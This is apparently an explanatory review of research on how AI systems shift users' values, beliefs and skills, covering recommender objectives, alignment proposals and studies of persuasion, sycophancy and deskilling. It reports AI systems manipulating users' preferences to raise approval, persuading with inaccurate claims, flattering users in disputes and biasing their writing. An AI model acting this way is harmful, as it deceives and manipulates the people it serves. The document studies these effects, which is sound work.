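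Carroll and colleagues illustrate lock-in with a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever task he does. If he starts out caring only about deliveries, a robot that serves his initial values has a reason to stop him from ever handling an onion, even when that would help the team, because he might get to like it. A robot that adds up his enjoyment as he goes has a reason to make him like onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so he could enjoy himself more often. It may block the plates until he gives up on deliveries and starts on the onions.

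### Long and short horizons

In Bob's case, influence becomes worthwhile after three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about systems that add up approval moment by moment. In their simplified world, there are finitely many states and no chance events, and a person has two possible sets of values. The system can switch her from the original set to the new one, and she can't switch back. Suppose some policy that makes the switch would earn a higher long-run average score by her new values than any policy could earn by her original values without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every best policy makes the switch.

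A system that adds up its user's approval can have a reason to change the user's values, because the change lowers approval once but can raise it every day afterward. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth gives her assistant 10 points of approval a day in January, and that it could teach her values that would lead her to give it 11. Teaching her those values would annoy her and lower her approval by 300 points in total. If the system adds up her approval over more than 300 days after the change, it will teach her the new values, however much she would have objected in January. This depends on counting distant approval in full. If each day counted 1% less than the day before, the extra point a day would never add up to more than about 100, which is less than the 300 points lost.

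The theorem describes the best policy for a given objective, but a real system may never learn that policy. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether today's recommender systems learn harmful strategies that take a long time to work.

No planning horizon is safe in general, although the result seems to favour short ones. A system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a strategy that needs ten, and it won't accept a loss today for approval next year. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves readers distrustful later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. A system with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait drives people away, and YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon might also let the system discover how to make viewers addicted. In one constructed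 example, the system gains from influencing the person only when its horizon is 6 to 15 steps.

### Eight objectives

Since changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, the designer has to choose which values the objective uses to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that values θ give to step t, and Σ means the sum over all steps. The person's values are θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. V(θ, π) is the expected total score of policy π under values θ.

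| Objective | What the system aims for | Rationale | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest Σ R(θ_t, t) | The person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. | It rewards the system for creating values that are easy to satisfy, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | The highest Σ R(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight. | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over one step. |
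| Initial reward | The highest Σ R(θ_0, t) | A system should gain nothing by changing values if the new ones don't count. | It can lock in Bob's values and make Derek miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest sum, over steps and values, of P(the person would hold θ at step t without the system) × R(θ, t) | People's values develop anyway, and the system should keep up. | It gives up on helping people's values improve further, and still pushes Derek into poetry. |
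| Constrained real-time reward | The highest Σ R(θ_t, t), provided values develop as they would without the system | Once influence is impossible, it is safe to serve the moment. | It forbids welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction. |
| Myopic reward | The highest R(θ_t, t) at each step | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people. | It chooses clickbait, and is less capable. |
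| Privileged reward | The highest Σ R(θ*, t), where θ* is one chosen set of values | Some values are the right ones to serve. | Somebody has to choose θ*, and serving it can still change the person. |
| ParetoUD | V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, doing nothing) for every reachable θ, with no other such policy better by one θ and at least as good by the rest | The person should have no reason to wish the system away, whatever she comes to value. | Often only inaction passes. |

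Some of the philosophical positions can be written as formulas. Initial reward is the earlier-values view, final reward is the simplest later-values view, and natural shifts reward uses the values a person would have had without the technology. Real-time reward is close to Bykvist's idea that the person living a life should score it. None of the eight formulas gives different selves a mixture of weights, as Pettigrew does, though a designer could write one that did.

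Under final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He goes back to longing for a poet's life, and so he approves of the years he spent living one. A system that serves the values a user holds in hindsight can therefore gain by influencing what those values are.

Privileged reward would be the best answer if engineers could tell a person's true values apart from her mistakes and moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that they can. Inferring her values from her behaviour requires knowing which of her choices were mistakes, and researchers have shown that behaviour alone is not, in general, enough to identify both the values and the mistakes. Asking her what she would want if she were calm and fully informed doesn't solve the problem, because no real person reaches that state of mind.

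### Why the safest rule often permits only inaction

ParetoUD adds a way to choose among policies that pass the demanding test of "unambiguously desirable" conduct. ParetoUD rules out a policy if another passing policy is better by one set of values and at least as good by all the others. Doing nothing always passes the test, because the test compares each policy with doing nothing and accepts ties.

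Often only inaction passes the rule. Showing Bob conspiracy material is always worse than inaction by his original values, so the system can never do it. The same reasoning stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Each further set of values a person could come to hold is another that could rule an action out, and over many years Ruth could come to value many different things. The rule forbids giving her an assistant if even one possible Ruth would be slightly worse off by her own values, however much the others gain. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no helpful action passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

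The rule can also permit too much. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system could frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This passes ParetoUD because he does at least as well as before by each set of values he could hold. But Charlie now worries about his water and rates his day at −5, down from −1. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess. Pettigrew's unhappy parent posed the same problem for the double requirement.

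Designers also have to define what it means for a system to do nothing, since a news feed, unlike a personal trainer, can't stay silent and has to show something. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose as their default the posts that a site ranking by users' votes would show, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

They conclude that designers can be cautious and risk leaving people without help, or can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. They remain fairly optimistic, because parents, teachers and friends often help people in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. A company may be less reliable than a friend, though, since it can profit from influence that its users would not want.

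### Constructive alignment

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 assume that AI systems will change people and suggest ways to govern the change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people's preferences are layered, keep changing, and are shaped partly by the tools people use. When Ruth reaches for the send button, her immediate wish is to be done, but she also wants to get the grant, sees herself as a careful writer, and holds more general values such as honesty. A system that learns only from her taps will serve her wish to be done.

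Their model separates some things that Carroll and colleagues' model combines. It tracks beliefs separately from preferences, and it treats the design of the product separately from what the system does within it. Ruth's assistant may learn to write a better draft, but someone at the company decided to put that draft above every message. The system then tries to improve the person's wellbeing, as far as it can estimate it, within five limits:

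- **Inner coherence.** It should not set a person's layers of preference against each other for long. An assistant that helps a man earn ever more for his family, until he never sees them, would break this limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, by the values she then holds, the person should not strongly wish that an available alternative had happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy, either at any one time or in total.
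- **Epistemic integrity.** Errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits are more useful together than separately. Bob would pass reflective endorsement after his conversion, because he would look back on it with approval, but he would fail epistemic integrity, because the system has given him many false beliefs. Ruth's loss of interest in writing her own letters is harder to catch, since it need not involve any false belief, so bounded influence would have to be the main protection.

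That limit compares the average preferences a person would have under the system with the average she would have under the baseline. Let m measure how much Ruth cares about writing on her own, and suppose it would stay at 5 without the assistant. If the assistant would certainly lower m to 2, the gap is 3. But if it were equally likely to lower m to 2 or raise it to 8, the average would still be 5 and the gap would be zero, although Ruth would change a great deal either way. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would detect such changes. A more basic problem is that the limit measures how much a person changes but not whether the change is good for her, so a literacy class might count as much against the limit as a year of flattery.

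Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting, so that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose life is already heading towards addiction or violence. They do not specify how large the limits should be or how to measure most of the quantities, so designers can use the proposal to identify the decisions they face but must make those decisions themselves.

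### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts earlier, with how engineers represent what people want. A ranking of options doesn't include the reasons for it. If a woman puts her career before her friendships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. Rankings also can't distinguish moral progress from a change of fashion. When people stop accepting slavery because they come to believe in everyone's dignity, a model of preferences shows only that their rankings have changed.

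Written principles don't solve this. Suppose a company tells its assistant to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could help him pass by answering or help him learn by refusing, and it can't tell from the word "helpful" which to do. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models, which define what kind of thing a value is and how values relate to each other. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says.

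Under a model of this kind, one value might count as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect for the person she is talking to, which would explain when each should come first. An AI system could use this test to distinguish learning from drift. If Ruth's assistant noticed that she had stopped caring about first drafts, it could ask what she now pays attention to in a letter, and whether that includes what used to matter to her.

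One group has tried a method for collecting values in this form. Participants discussed with a language model how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first said that it should tell her not to, because the Bible forbids it. When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants also judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers used their answers to map which values people considered wiser in which situations. Edelman and colleagues, some of whom worked on this method, report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

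That is encouraging evidence that people with opposed views can accept a common procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure found what they really value. A believer may hold that obeying scripture is itself the value and that talk of mentors weakens it. The language model conducting the interview could also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

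### Designing for flourishing, and the charge of paternalism

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that an assistant can avoid every listed harm without doing its users much good. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants developers to aim at human flourishing, including health, meaning, good character and close relationships. They also hope that a system with this aim would be less prone to flattery, so that engineers would not have to correct each fault as it appeared.

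The obvious objection is paternalism. An assistant that serves Ruth's flourishing when she has asked for a quick draft is acting on someone else's view of what is good for her. A friend who did this would be one influence among many, but a company may apply the same view to millions of people, who might not notice. The same worry applies on a small scale to Diana's trainer. It may be right that she will be glad of the exercise, but she may still be entitled to skip it.

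Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life could push people towards a narrow set of values, with this presented as kindness. They propose letting users decide what the system should aim for. A user could choose a tool that follows instructions, or authorise one that helps her live up to her longer-term goals. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which others set the goals or enforce them on her behalf.

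Edelman and colleagues answer differently. They say their models constrain the form of values and leave the content to each person or community. This is only partly convincing, because the models don't count addictions, passing fads or political slogans as values, and somebody has to decide which wishes belong in those groups. The exclusions are probably right in most cases, but they are judgements about what matters in a life, and a user might dispute them.

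Kanwal and Tran point out that every product influences its users, even if its designer refuses to think about influence. A company therefore can't build a neutral assistant. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and public health campaigns already shape people's preferences on purpose. Their argument doesn't show that a company may aim for whatever changes it thinks best, because a school usually answers to parents and a government, while a company may answer mainly to its shareholders.

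Consent seems the strongest of these replies, but it works best when the user's values are stable. Some time after telling her assistant not to order unhealthy food, Alice tells it to ignore the ban and order her fast food. Refusing would override her current wishes, but obeying at once would make her earlier request pointless. The assistant could ask her to wait a day before the ban lifts, which would stop most passing cravings but still allow a real change of mind. That works only if the assistant hasn't spent the intervening months soothing her worries about her health. When users never state a preference, the company has to choose for them, and the setting that keeps them subscribing may not be the one they would have chosen in advance.

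## Evidence on how AI changes what users value and approve

Companies and regulators often argue that a product benefits its users because they choose it, would pay for it or rate it highly. If the product has changed what they want, this evidence may show only that they have become attached to it. One way to find out, which economists have tried with Facebook, is to take the product away for a while and then ask users again.

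### Four weeks without Facebook

Facebook is free, so economists can't use its price to measure how much it benefits users. They can instead measure willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment a person would take to give something up. If a user would leave Facebook for a month for $50 but not for $49, economists would value her benefit from that month at $50.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) report a randomised experiment in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher wellbeing and became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and valued it less.

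Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers gain from Facebook. But the lower valuations could have several causes. Users may have discovered that life without Facebook was better than they had expected, in which case the lower figure better reflects the values they held all along. Or a habit may have weakened, which would mean that Facebook had created part of the desire that economists were measuring. Users may also have got used to being without Facebook, as von Weizsäcker's theory of adaptive tastes would predict, in which case the lower figure would be no more accurate than the higher one.

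The rise in wellbeing suggests that users did more than get used to being without Facebook. A hedonist would say they had been demanding payment to do something that made them feel better. Someone who also values knowledge for its own sake would count the news they missed as a loss. Mill might trust the people who left, because they had recently lived both with and without Facebook, though four weeks may be too short to show what a year without it is like.

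### What users say generative AI is worth

Economists have since applied the same measure to AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person considered one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The March 2026 survey covered 1,908 users.

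The economists then fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting = Λ(α + β ln p).

Here p is the sum offered, α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data, and Λ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The median willingness to accept is the sum at which the probability is one half. To find the mean, the economists add up the share of users who would refuse at each price, from zero to $500. They then multiply it by the number of adult users and by twelve months:

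$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year.

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026, which is 58% higher. The growth since March came from new users, and the average valuation fell slightly.

The median in March was about $11, so half of all users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. A minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. About 12% refused even $500, so the mean may be too low. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the offer is real.

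A more basic problem is that willingness to accept measures the current gap between life with AI and life without it, which can widen because life with AI gets better or because life without it gets worse. Suppose Ruth's life in January would score 100 with the assistant and 90 without it. By December she depends on it, and the scores are 85 and 50. The measured benefit has risen from 10 to 35, although she is worse off than if she had never started using it. A loss of skill could cause this, and so could a collective trap like the one among TikTok users.

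Created wants also raise the figure, as when the most Ruth would pay for the assistant rose from 20 a month to 60. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI, and the median valuation was about $37 a month higher among frequent users than among infrequent users. Frequent users may use AI more because it helps them more, or they may value it more because they have come to rely on it. A single question isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

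Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out "digital addiction" and gains or losses of expertise. They attribute the growth in valuations to better models, which is plausible. Some of the benefit comes from satisfying wants that people had long before chatbots. In the March survey, 83% of users looked for information with AI and 55% sought practical guidance. A tenant who learns how to get her deposit back, for example, is better off by almost any values she might hold.

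An experiment like the one on Facebook would help to separate the two. Researchers could pay some users to go without AI for two months, test their unaided work, and ask them at the start and the end how much they would want to be paid to give up AI. If users asked for much less at the end, habit or mistaken expectations had probably raised their first figure. If they still asked for as much but had not recovered their old skills, part of the payment would compensate them for dependence.

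### Conversations that change attitudes

Persuasion experiments record each person's opinion before and after a conversation, whereas surveys of existing users can't show what they thought before they started using AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Some talked to an AI system instructed to persuade them and others to a human persuader. A comparison group talked to an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

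In the first two experiments, AI systems moved people about 14 points further towards the position than the neutral chat did. Ordinary people recruited as persuaders moved them about 5 points further, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further after roughly eight hours of paid research. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

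The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost at once with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

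Participants mostly failed to notice the inaccuracies. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims they had read that were false. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine, or ask them to guess. If false claims persuade people as easily as true ones, their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that they have learned something.

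Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

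The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with the neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

These results are partly reassuring for Ruth, because one conversation with a system trying hard to persuade her would probably have little effect on her politics by next year. But she talks to the same assistant every day, so each conversation could renew an influence before it fades. Or she might grow used to its arguments and discount them. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

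### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

An assistant can also influence people who only want help with their writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

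Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about public issues while an autocomplete system offered biased ways to finish their sentences. In a survey straight afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale's range, so the immediate effect looks similar in size to that of the persuasive conversations, although the studies used different questions.

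Most participants didn't notice that the AI's suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning them before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. The biased suggestions also had more effect than prepared arguments did. One explanation is that people who write a view down come to see it as their own.

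*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another way this could happen. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They could therefore sincerely agree with each suggestion they accepted and still produce a text that leaned towards the assistant's views. If Ruth's assistant suggested only cheerful things to say to her brother, she could agree with every sentence and never write that she was hurt.

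AI may change people's views even when they only read its output. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle.

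The writing experiments measured opinions during or just after a single session. They don't show whether the shifts lasted as long as the small remaining effect Hackenburg and colleagues found, or whether someone who writes with the same biased assistant for a year develops settled new opinions.

### Beliefs, attitudes and deeper values

A person can change their opinion about a policy without changing their values. Suppose Ruth supports longer prison sentences because she wants less crime. An AI assistant shows her figures suggesting that longer sentences don't reduce crime, and she believes them and stops supporting the policy. She still wants less crime. If the figures are right, she is now better at pursuing that goal. If they are wrong, she has been misled about how to achieve it, and she may never find out.

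Deeper values are the principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations, such as caring more about honesty than about loyalty. The experiments on policy can't show directly whether these changed, because they measured views on particular policies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that factual claims were important, which suggests that much of the change in those views came through beliefs. They also cite experiments in which AI talked people into or out of conspiracy theories, and one in which it changed people's moral stance on an issue, though a new stance on one issue might also come from a new belief.

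The evidence on policy attitudes also covers a longer period, now extending to about ten months after one conversation. Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion, including one on conspiracy theories, stopped at one or two months. There is no comparable long-term evidence on deeper values, which matter most when Ruth's January and December judgements conflict.

Such evidence will be hard to get because researchers would need to follow people for years and compare them with similar people who didn't use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on an estimate that 56% of American adults were using generative AI by late 2025, and adults who still don't use it may differ from users in many other ways.

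### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments also place people in situations that researchers designed. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looks instead at 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, including lead author Mrinank Sharma, worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries.

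They looked for three kinds of distortion, which Ruth's relationship with her brother can illustrate:

- **Distorted beliefs about reality.** Ruth suspects that her brother is plotting to take the family house, and the assistant tells her she is right.
- **Distorted value judgements.** She asks whether he is a bad person, and adopts the assistant's verdict in place of her own.
- **Distorted actions.** She sends him a message that the assistant wrote, although it doesn't express what she cares about.

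The study mainly measures the potential for these distortions, because a transcript rarely shows what a person really values or does next. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but whether that causes harm depends on how the doctor behaves. A conversation might therefore count as risky even if Ruth copies out a message that says exactly what she feels.

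About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rates of severe potential to distort value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

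In many of these cases, users asked for the influence by asking whether they were in the wrong or what to say next, and then seemed to accept the answer. Distorted beliefs most often came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already suspected, and seldom from the assistant making something up.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had taken an action at odds with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and then returned to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign of a distorted value judgement that had taken hold, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had gradually changed would have no reason to do that, so the study can't measure how often this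 happens.

The exact rates are uncertain. The AI classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so calling a moderate case mild would still count as within one level. The data cover a single company's product, and outsiders can't read the conversations. The researchers have published their classification instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own assistants.

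### When users approve of risky conversations

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend.

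The rise came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. They may also have sent fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes as the assistant made fewer of them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

The same ratings are more direct evidence on whether approval shows benefit. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of conversations are risky, and that users give a thumbs up to 70% of the risky ones and 60% of the rest. A thumbs up would then raise the chance that a conversation was risky from 5% to about 5.8%, which would make it very slight evidence of risk and no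 evidence of safety.

Users may still have had good reasons to approve. A man who dreads writing to his landlord may want the assistant to write the message for him, and be right to feel relieved when it does. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others. It also has no ratings of alternative answers by the same users, so it can't show that they preferred the risky ones.

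Users gave far fewer thumbs up than average when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. When there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, they still gave more thumbs up than average, and most went on believing what they had been told. Asking users to judge later would therefore expose some harms but miss others, because people who still hold a false belief will go on approving of the conversation that led them to it.

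Direct measures of wellbeing could be used to check users' approval, as they were with Facebook. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to mental and social wellbeing. These results don't rule out other benefits, such as time saved or better work.

The researchers also tested a program like those engineers use to score answers in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the program's scores to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the rest. The program had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its scores didn't reflect the users' apparent preference for risky conversations, but they didn't counteract it either.

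## Evidence on how AI changes users' judgement and skill

Judgement and skill may be part of a good life in themselves, as objective list theories and the capability approach hold. People also need them to tell whether a technology has been good for them. When Ruth decides in December whether to keep the assistant, she has to rely on judgement that a year of using it may have improved or weakened.

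Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant benefits half of its users and harms the other half. At first, 90% of those who benefit and 30% of those who are harmed approve of it, so a user who approves has a 75% chance of having benefited. If a year of use worsens users' judgement, so that 75% of those harmed approve, that chance falls to about 55%. If the year improves their judgement, so that 95% of those who benefit and 10% of those harmed approve, it rises to about 90%.

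The overall approval rate moves the other way, rising from 60% to about 83% if users' judgement gets worse and falling to about 53% if it gets better. A company that taught its users to judge well could therefore see its ratings drop, even though its product did as much good as before.

If an assistant makes people worse at weighing evidence, it also makes the "as judged by themselves" test less reliable, because their survey answers become a poorer guide to what they would say on reflection.

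### Advice that always agrees

Flattery could weaken users' judgement and raise their approval of the AI at the same time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with disputes between people. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the test cases came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases that the forum had decided against the writer.

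Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight exchanges. Some talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour and others to a version that disapproved of it. On scales from 1 to 7, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than the second group.

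In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their ratings were larger. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice. Many described the system that agreed with them as fair or objective, and those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Participants who knew the reply came from an AI system trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced both groups equally. A less friendly tone also made no difference to participants' judgements.

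The experiments had no neutral version of the AI for comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from people giving in to an AI that criticised them. In the imagined disputes, forum readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so being more willing to apologise was probably an improvement. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

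Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as agreement. The study measured intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know whether anyone's relationships suffered, or whether a year of agreeable advice would make someone a worse judge of disputes in general.

### Accepting answers without checking

An assistant can weaken users' judgement without flattering them, because people may stop using their judgement when an answer is already on the screen. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from handing over a limited task while continuing to think, as a driver does with satellite navigation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), their three experiments involved more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials.

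The puzzles in these experiments all had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles, and about two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly arranged for it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

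People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time. That last figure may exaggerate the harm, because many of them would have made the same mistake alone, so the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

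The AI was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. If people kept relying on it in the same way, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time to avoid lowering their average accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. More worryingly, people's confidence in their answers rose by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their accuracy.

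Participants hadn't stopped thinking altogether, since they rejected 20% of the wrong answers they saw and only 7% of the right ones. But Shaw and Nave report that surrender persisted under time pressure, and when participants had incentives to answer correctly and received feedback on each puzzle.

### Working without AI afterwards

These puzzles show how people behave while they have access to AI. To find out whether AI has changed their abilities, researchers have to test them after removing that access.

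*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed with teachers and avoided giving away the answer, and some without AI. In practice sessions, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the hinting version by 127%.

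All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, while those who had used hints did about as well as the group without a chatbot. The students who had learned less did not realise it, and many would probably have said, if asked, that the chatbot had helped them learn.

Those students were still learning, but deskilling in the strict sense happens when people who already have an ability lose it because a tool now does the work. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

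*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The fall might have other causes, because the study was not randomised. Once AI was available, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from those they examined before, and the two periods covered different seasons. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors.

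If the fall is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose they find adenomas in 34% of examinations with AI (an invented figure). They would then find more overall than before only if they had AI for more than about half of their examinations. The size of AI's benefit is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials found promising gains in detection, but later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on them.

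### Programmers learning something new

A doctor who loses a skill may notice that she used to be better, but someone who never acquires the skill has no past ability to compare with. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning a skill. They had 52 programmers use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and it could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

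The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not finish the programming task significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the typical programmer with AI ran into only one error while working, compared with three for the typical programmer without it.

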